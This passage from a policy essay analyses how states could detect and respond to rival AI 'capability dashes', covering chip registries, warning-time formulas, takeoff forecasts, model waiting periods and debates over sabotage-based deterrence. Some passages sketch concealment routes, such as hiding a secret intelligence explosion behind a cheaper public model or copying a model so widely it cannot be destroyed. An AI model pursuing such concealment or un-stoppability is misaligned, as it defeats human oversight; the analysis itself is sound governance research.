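Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden sites as a separate problem that governments would have to solve as well as checking declared ones. A good chip registry would help with both, because a covert project would have to get its chips from somewhere. It would help least with chips that a state had secretly acquired before the registry began, which is why the AI 2040 model concentrates on the year before the deal.

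### What changes without an agreement

No agreement of this kind is in force, so the AI 2040 estimates describe much better conditions for detection than intelligence services have today.

| Condition | Under Plan A | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of existing chips | Declarations covering about 99% of compute | Outsiders could not name the owners of 22% at the end of 2025 |
| Inspections | Part of the deal | None between the United States and China |
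| New chips | Governments track them | American law did not require location checks as of mid-November 2026 |
| An undeclared cluster | A violation in itself | Usually legal and often commercial |

Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much outsiders miss under current conditions. The cases Epoch AI could document add up to about 360,000 H100-equivalents less than its median estimate of all smuggled compute. That gap was about 1.8% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, which is above the top of the AI 2040 interval. The comparison is loose, because smugglers moved these chips over several years and probably sold them to many buyers. But no single government program coordinated them.

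An agreement would also make the evidence easier to interpret. In the earlier example, a satellite alarm raised the estimated chance of a dangerous project from 10% to 57% because only 5% of rivals without one would have set it off. If ordinary commercial building set it off 20% of the time, the same alarm would raise the estimate to only 25%. Under Plan A, analysts would only have to show that an undeclared cluster existed, whereas today they would also have to show what it was for.

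Some AI activities would be hard to check even under an agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) outlines workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. States would probably be just as reluctant to open the military sites where a covert project might be located.

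In 2026, the think tank IFP recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. It also recommended public research on verification and a fully verifiable data center. The agencies may already have better methods than the public knows about. Judging by the public evidence, they would probably notice a new site with a million H100-equivalents, but they could easily miss a project of that size inside data centers they already knew about.

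## Warning time against the speed of a capability dash

A state that finds a dangerous AI project may still be too late to stop it. That depends partly on the length of the capability dash, a rapid push from a known level of AI to a strategically decisive one. Warning time is the part of the dash that remains after the watching state has detected it. In that time the state has to confirm what it has found, decide how to respond and carry out the response:

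time to spare = length of the dash − (time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act)

If the four steps take nine months, the state has three months to spare in a 12-month dash but responds three months too late in a six-month one.

The dash ends once nobody can stop the project, which could happen before it produces superintelligence. For example, the owner might copy a sufficiently capable model to so many places that no attack could destroy every copy.

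### What takes time

Detection depends on how often a state looks and whether there is anything to see. Analysts who photograph a region once a month will see newly cleared land about two weeks after work starts, on average. They can't photograph a laboratory reassigning its chips, so they have to wait for an informant, an intercepted message or an unexpected product.

METR's study of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how long confirmation might take. Even with the company's cooperation, METR needed 11 weeks to estimate that progress had roughly doubled. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A foreign intelligence service with a few stolen documents would probably need longer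 or have to accept more doubt.

After a warning, leaders need time to consult allies, consider diplomacy and judge the risk of retaliation. Israel bombed Syria's reactor about six months after confirming what it was. Leaders who thought they had only weeks would presumably move faster but have less chance to catch a mistake.

The time needed to act depends on preparation. A missile can reach a known building quickly, while a cyberattack may require months of work to get into the target's systems. The attack also has to succeed, and Abecassis notes in his essay for MIRI that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Developers can also restart a sabotaged training run from an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. Such an attack lengthens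 the dash, and the attacker has to keep finding and hitting the project until the developers give up.

### Construction and training

A dash that needs a new data center is fairly slow. Among the large American sites that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025, the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of total power ranged from one year (the owner's plan for Colossus 2) to 3.6 years. Allowing for cooling and other overheads, a one-gigawatt site with the same mix of chips as Colossus 2 would hold about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

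A project can start using a data center before the whole site is finished. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center would open in March 2026, 18 months before the last. Analysts who assume a dash will begin only when the site is complete could therefore overestimate their warning time by more than a year.

Training is quicker. Eth and Davidson consider whether the months needed to train a model from scratch could limit an intelligence explosion, and conclude that developers may have ways around this. One reason to agree is that training takes months largely because developers make their runs as big as their chips allow. A million H100-equivalents running at 30% of peak speed could in principle repeat the computation used to train GPT-5 in a little over a day. A laboratory in a hurry could train smaller models more often, or keep improving one it already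 had.

The time a laboratory needs to go from one generation of AI to the next also limits how explosive the growth can be. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and argues that earlier models neglected it. If the first generation takes 12 weeks and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten generations take about 24 weeks, and a thousand take almost exactly the same time. But if no generation can take less than four weeks, ten take 50 weeks and a thousand take more than 75 years. Ord shows that growth can head toward infinity at a fixed date only if the generation time falls rapidly toward zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without such a fall, so a minimum training time would give a rival more warning but not necessarily enough.

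### From automated research to superintelligence

The least certain part of the dash is the time from automated research to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years, and contrast this with a claim they attribute to Abecassis, that a recursion could take only days to weeks. His essay does not give those figures. He wrote that some people find it plausible that a recursion would go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Whether it would be too fast also depends on how quickly the rivals can act. If they needed nine months to respond, a six-month recursion would be too fast, even though it falls within Hendrycks and Khoja's range.

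The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Its 2025 scenario, AI 2027, came with a *Takeoff Forecast* that modeled how fast AI would improve after it could do all of a laboratory's programming. The *Takeoff Forecast* estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then adjusted for how much AI would speed up the work. In the model, which held compute fixed, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before.

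The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced this. It includes growth in compute and the need for experiments, and it gives a large role to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In its median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations.

Small differences in that ratio greatly change how long the doublings take. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take less than ten months. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, ten doublings take about six and a half years. Progress is faster in the full model because compute and programming improve too.

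The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the model's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, trusts it less on how fast takeoff will be than on when takeoff will begin.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the group's forecasts to include the time it takes to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In November, METR's findings persuaded all the forecasters that AI would probably be able to replace a laboratory's entire research staff in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The November revision mainly moved the start of the dash closer, but it also suggests that the milestones could come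 within months of each other.

Cotra, Tom Davidson and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have also made recent estimates. Lifland and colleagues report Davidson's simple model. Patel (2026) says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that until a few months earlier he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade.

| Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
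| Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025 | Recursion to superintelligence | Months to years |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Fully automated programming to superintelligence | 26% chance in under a year and 43% in under three; 30% and 60% after adjusting by judgment |
| Davidson, November 2026 | The present to superintelligence, if software alone can keep accelerating | About a year |
| Cotra, November 2026 | The present to superintelligence, if the current acceleration compounds | Within a year |
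| Patel, November 2026 | The present to AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

None of these forecasters expects a takeoff to last only days or weeks, but they do not all use the same start and end points, and several rely on METR's study. Some writers, including the futurist Ramez Naam in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), doubt that a fast takeoff will happen at all.

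Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are slippery terms, and suggests measuring takeoff by how much AI speeds up progress in physical technology. This measure makes sense for a military rival, because a weapon design is not a threat until someone builds the weapon. Building it could add months or years to the dash. A watching state couldn't rely on the extra time, though, because a decisive cyberattack might not require new hardware.

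### Three scenarios

The table below applies the formula to three hypothetical projects, using illustrative numbers in months. Each scenario allows two months to decide and one to act. The first two assume a large site needs six months of automated research to reach a decisive capability, which is near the fast end of published estimates.

| | New gigawatt site | Known commercial cluster switched to research | Smaller hidden cluster |
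|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the dash | 30 | 6 | 48 |
| Time to detect | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Time to confirm | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Time to decide | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Time to act | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Time to spare** | **15** | **−3** | **9** |
| Latest detection that leaves enough time | Month 19 | The first day | Month 33 |

In this case, a new site takes 24 months to build, so the watching state has plenty of time even if it needs eight months to work out what the site is for. At the speed planned for Colossus 2, construction would take 12 months, leaving the state only three months to spare.

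The result also assumes that analysts can identify the site's purpose during construction. Companies are building commercial data centers of the same size, so analysts might have to wait until the chips are running. That would leave six months, all of which would be used if it then took three months to confirm, two to decide and one to act. The long construction would still have given them time to recruit sources and make plans.

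When a rival uses a known cluster, the buildings, chips, power supply and staff are already in place, so the dash consists only of the research. Even if a state detected the switch on the first day, it would need the whole six months to respond.

A laboratory could also reach full automation through small steps that each look like ordinary business, so there may be no recognizable first day. Customers might not notice anything wrong. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a company could keep serving them with a smaller, cheaper model while its best model did research, or could blame a technical fault for a delayed release. The three months allowed for detection are therefore optimistic.

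Forecasting would not necessarily have given enough warning. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by then below 4%. These forecasters work on this question full time, so an intelligence service could easily have been surprised too.

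For the known cluster, there is either ample warning or none, depending on which view of takeoff speed is right. The next table holds the response at nine months and varies only the length of the dash.

| Length of the dash | Time to spare |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −8.5 months |
| 3 months | −6 months |
| 6 months | −3 months |
| 12 months | 3 months |
| 3 years | 27 months |

If the dash took two weeks, no plausible improvement in intelligence gathering would help, and the state would have to prevent the dash from starting. If it took three years, fairly slow spying would be enough. The published forecasts give substantial weight to dashes both shorter and longer than nine months.

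A project with a hidden cluster of perhaps 100,000 H100-equivalents would progress more slowly, so a state could take two years to find it and still respond in time. But the state might never find it. If the state had a 30% chance of finding the cluster each year, it would have about an even chance of finding it within two years and just over a 60% chance by month 33, the last month that leaves enough time to respond. At 10% a year, the chance by month 33 would be 25%.

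The hidden cluster is the hardest to locate, and the known one is the hardest to stop in time.

### What would lengthen the warning

An earlier threshold would give the watching state more time. For instance, the state could begin a serious investigation when AI doubled a laboratory's rate of progress, rather than waiting for fully autonomous research. If Lifland and colleagues' forecasts are right, the gap between the speedup they see today and a fully automated research staff could be about three to 20 months, depending on which of their methods is most accurate. A six-month gap would turn the known cluster's three-month shortfall into a three-month surplus.

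That gain could disappear if an earlier sign were harder to confirm. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from well below a doubling to well above it, and a foreign service that needed six months instead of three to settle the question would have no time to spare. Companies with no plan to dominate anyone would also cross an early threshold. Anthropic may already have done so, so crossing it would make more sense as a reason to investigate than to attack.

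Standing collection would shorten the time needed to detect and confirm a dash. An intelligence service that already had sources in a laboratory, and knew how it normally used its chips, could recognize a change much sooner than one that started recruiting after the first alarm. Such collection has to begin years before anyone needs it. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND's recent AI strategy for the United States calls for tools to understand frontier AI abroad, including the compute behind it. Eth and Davidson also recommend monitoring for early signs that software is improving itself.

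RAND also wants governments to prepare emergency plans, which would speed up the decision. Suppose that good sources cut detection to one month and confirmation to two, and that prepared plans cut the decision and the action to two weeks each. The total would fall from nine months to four, leaving two months to spare in a six-month dash.

Some steps could also overlap, although the formula treats them as a sequence. Leaders could debate their options while analysts were still confirming the evidence, which alone would save up to two months in the case of the known cluster. Asking the rival for an explanation would take little time, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. But a government that is better prepared to act quickly could also do more damage by acting on a false alarm.

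### Waiting periods between models

Slowing the dash would help as much as speeding up the response. In November 2026, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed requiring a company that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build better ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own models.

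Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days. The total is longer than a single wait because the delays add up across successive AI models, but it stays small because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

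Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the same family of models, so the results are not independent. In those models, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland called the assumptions generous because they apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), where he calls the 14-day promise inadequate. He imagines that only six more generations of models might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

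A few months could still matter to a watching state. If the 60-day wait lengthened the dash at the known cluster by the full 126 days, the state would have about one month to spare instead of being three months short. But a government trying to dominate its rivals would have the most reason to ignore the wait, and American legislation would not bind a Chinese laboratory.

A rival would also have great difficulty checking whether a company was observing the waiting period. Someone metering a site's power use may be able to see when a training run ends, but developers keep improving a model after its main training, so it isn't obvious when the wait should begin. The chips would stay busy during the wait because researchers could keep using the older model. The company could also run the new model for permitted purposes such as safety tests. To tell those tests from forbidden research, an outsider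 would need internal records of which model did which task and why. People could also disagree about whether a model was "significantly" more capable in the first place.

Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, and they could examine such records. Their findings would reassure a rival only if it saw them and trusted the evaluators, and Beijing would have reason to doubt people chosen by an American company or regulator. Spies could check a long wait more easily than a short one. An informant who reported monthly would report two or three times during a 60- to 90-day wait, but might not report at all during a 14-day one. A reliable report that researchers were already using the new model would reveal a breach, but a lack of such reports would be only weak evidence that the company was waiting.

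Outsiders could verify a pause in large training runs more easily, because those runs have a distinctive pattern of power use, but the pause would achieve much less. Lifland's model suggests that delaying one main training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

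## What imperfect observation means for deterrence

A threat to sabotage dangerous AI projects will deter a government only if that government expects its rival to notice such a project in time to stop it, and expects to be left alone if it holds back. Poor observation weakens both expectations.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that for deterrence to work, states would consistently have to detect and sabotage dangerous projects before a rival could gain a decisive advantage.

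Mistaken attacks also weaken deterrence. Suppose a government expects its rival to catch and sabotage a dangerous project 60% of the time, and to sabotage a harmless one by mistake 5% of the time. Starting a dangerous project then raises the chance of an attack by 55 percentage points. If the rival sabotaged harmless projects 40% of the time, starting a dangerous one would add only 20 points, even though the rival was just as good at catching dangerous projects. By holding back, the government would give up a possible decisive lead for little extra safety. Iraq, for example, had given up its nuclear program but was still invaded in 2003.

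### Arnold's four problems

In August 2025, Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that MAIM depends on better observation than the United States and China can manage. Arnold considers chips, compute and data centers poor proxies for progress toward superintelligence, because new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. The problem is most serious when a rival already has large data centers, because a rival with few chips would probably have to get more, and analysts might notice.

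Progress could also outpace monitoring. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" that lasts minutes, hours or days. Most current forecasts are for a much slower takeoff, but even one lasting six months could be too fast for a state to respond.

Arnold's next concern is that development is spread among many organizations. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, as are several in allied European countries. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI-assisted verification could help if development becomes less centralized, but Arnold points out that the tools might arrive too late. For now this seems the least serious of the problems Arnold raises. Few of these laboratories have enough chips to dash ahead, so an intelligence service can concentrate on those that do.

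Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union tacitly gave each other some leeway to spy, but Arnold notes that botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalations. The risk is greater with hacking than with satellites, because a hacker who reads a laboratory's research also steals it.

Because of these problems, a government that suspects a rival is close to a breakthrough can either wait for better evidence and risk acting too late, or attack and risk being wrong. The rival knows this and may strike first because it expects an attack. Arnold calls the result a "preemptive spiral".

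### How much evidence justifies an attack

A simple rule describes the choice between waiting and attacking. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. A government that wants the lower expected cost attacks when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

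If it thinks a miss would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, it attacks once the chance of danger passes 10%.

| How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Chance of danger that justifies an attack | Harmless projects hit for each dangerous one, at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 1 |
| 3 times as bad | 25% | 3 |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 9 |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 99 |

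When the stakes are high, a government may therefore attack on weak evidence. In the earlier example, three searches for a hidden project found nothing, but the chance that one existed was still 1.3%, or 5.9% if concealment might defeat every method at once. A government that considered a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm would favor an attack in either case, even though it might not know what to hit.

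More searches might not reassure the government. In the second case, they could never lower the chance below 5.3%, which would be too high for any government that considered a miss more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm.

The rule assumes that an attack always works and does the attacker no harm if the project is dangerous. If the target retaliates whether or not its project is dangerous, the attacker always loses *F*. If the attack also stops a dangerous project only a fraction *s* of the time, it is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*s* × *M*). When *M*, the harm from a miss, is nine times *F*, the threshold is 11% for an attack that always works and 22% for one that works half the time. If it works only one time in ten, attacking is never worthwhile. Doubts about whether sabotage would work make mistaken attacks less likely, but they also make the threat of attack less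 convincing.

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous it would be to miss a rival's AI advance. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents and destroy them. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that advanced AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, partly because nobody could test one realistically, and that a defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, even a large AI lead would not let one nuclear power safely invade another, and both countries should demand much stronger evidence before attacking.

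Deterrence depends on what leaders believe about the military power that AI will bring, so Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, advises the leading country not to oversell it. That would be difficult for Washington, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make bold claims to investors and are heard much more widely than the government.

Some kinds of uncertainty can make an attack or a race less attractive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses a game-theory model of two competing states. When both are confident that superintelligence is possible, they are more inclined to race. Moderate doubt widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational for both, because neither can be sure that there is a race to win. This doubt is about the technology, so the result does not mean that states would be safer if they knew less about each other's projects.

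### Whether the danger comes from the threat or the race

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold and other critics in September 2025. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely but argue that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might start a war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

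Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that it would make an existing danger more manageable. States would discuss their red lines, begin with limited sabotage and escalate in steps, giving a rival a chance to back down. They would also avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance, and would work toward inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a government could panic about a rival's AI without having adopted a doctrine of sabotage. But their measures would affect the decision to attack in different ways. Talks and inspections would improve the evidence. Limited sabotage would reduce the harm from a mistake, as would Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal to build data centers far from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect international norms to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, which would reduce the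 diplomatic damage from an attack.

Making mistaken attacks less harmful would make it rational to attack on weaker evidence. If a miss was initially nine times as bad as a false alarm, and these measures cut the harm from a false alarm by two-thirds, the probability threshold for attacking would fall from 10% to under 4%. Mistaken attacks would be less destructive but probably more common. That could be an improvement if they stayed small, but much worse if even a few led to war.

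*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of war as high under a strategy of threatened sabotage and as medium if the American government mostly leaves its AI companies alone. It reverses these ratings for the risk of losing control of AI. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they suggest that threatening sabotage could make war more likely and loss of control less likely.

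In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND restates a criticism of MAIM that he made earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Mueller. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would also watch the other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

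These points are in some tension, since a threat that nobody would carry out is unlikely to start a war. But both could be true at different times. Leaders might dismiss the threat in a calm year and continue their projects, then carry it out in a crisis when they were frightened and short of information.

The three RAND researchers also argued that a state that stops an AI project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can still be useful if it slows a rival or steers it away from the riskiest methods. The RAND argument is strong if the red line rules out advanced AI altogether, but weaker if it rules out only an intelligence recursion, because a state that respected that line could keep a profitable AI industry. But a recursion is much harder to see from outside than a large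 data center.

Mazarr doubts that any country will gain a decisive lead in a single moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. If he is right, waiting for better evidence is less risky than Hendrycks and Khoja think. He accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden transition might still act on that belief.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A missile launch is easy to see, and the country under attack usually knows who is responsible, but AI progress is gradual and includes no event as clear as a launch. The American threat of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack could also deter sabotage, since China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

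Hendrycks and Khoja object that such comparisons treat MAIM as a promise to retaliate, when its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. This is a good answer to the problem of identifying attackers, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. But it makes the problem of visibility worse, because a state has to recognize a threat while it is still incomplete, rather than an attack that has already begun. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's post agreed that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thought this was not yet a serious problem because laboratories had terrible security and there were few frontier data centers.

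In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely such deterrence is to work against the United States. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would resort to serious sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months. The figures are personal judgments, but they show how several fairly likely steps can combine into an unlikely outcome.

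### What would improve observation

Each of the main remedies requires something from both the state under observation and the state observing it.

| Remedy | What the observed state has to do | What the observing state has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated spying | Leave satellites alone and accept some intrusion | Refrain from theft and sabotage |
| Voluntary transparency | Disclose alarming results as well as reassuring ones | Believe the disclosures and not use them to plan an attack |
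| Inspections | Admit foreigners to sites and records | Protect the secrets its inspectors learn |
| Earlier red lines | Give up some large commercial projects | Accept the same limits and leave permitted projects alone |

**Tolerated spying.** Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I (1972) to New START (2010) allowed each side to use its national technical means, such as satellites, and barred interference with the other's. Both sides could accept this partly because a satellite can count missile silos without revealing how to build a better missile. A satellite can also count data centers without revealing how to build better AI, so a similar rule for AI seems feasible. The United States and China could also promise not to disguise large data centers or hide their cooling equipment.

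Such a rule would help each side estimate the other's capacity, but it would reveal little about what the chips were doing. A state would also have to tolerate hackers and recruited agents for its rival to learn that. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want laboratories to have less than the highest level of security so that rivals could observe their work, but a government would then have to trust its rival not to steal or sabotage anything.

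**Voluntary transparency.** Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AI reaches human level, when states could badly misjudge each other. She thinks faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, considers speed itself dangerous because competition encourages companies to neglect safety. Governments could accept Kreps's case for openness without accepting her case for speed.

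Openness reassures a rival only if the truth is reassuring. If a laboratory honestly reported that AI systems had taken over its research, a fearful government might treat the report as grounds for an attack. Mueller adds that rivals tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions, and that they trust actions more than words. Sharing technology might reduce their hostility, but it could also make them more capable.

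Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. Promises about how a state would use superintelligence are even harder to make credible. Delaney points out that once the United States had an overwhelming advantage, ordinary international pressure could no longer make it keep its promises. He considers whether the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would constrain itself this way. China would also need a way to verify the training.

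Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need access to code, data and plans for using the systems, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. States could accept nuclear inspections more easily because a visit to a power plant revealed little about their armed forces.

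The argument is strongest for inspections of AI research. Inspectors who only count chips or measure their power use would learn much less about a state's secrets, so governments might accept those inspections first. But such inspections would not show whether people or AI systems were directing the research. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This could help identify weapons, but a dangerous research project could still take place in an ordinary commercial laboratory.

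Even a strong legal right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power. For AI, governments would have to be willing to demand inspections as well as accept them.

Abecassis's proposal for MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of compute. This would give more warning and cause fewer false alarms, but states would also give up more by holding back, which strengthens RAND's argument about what they lose by stopping. The United States would have to give up the most, because it has the most compute, and it would want confidence that China was not hiding chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that making threatened sabotage reliable might require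 so much coordination between states that the result would resemble a joint system for shutting down dangerous AI anywhere in the world.

Some RAND researchers would rely less on restricting a rival and more on being able to withstand an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. This would make attacks less worthwhile, and the United States could start without China's consent. Greater resilience would not help either country learn what the other was building, and some forms of protection would make this harder. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China adopted the same policy, both countries would be harder to attack, but each would know less about the other's progress.
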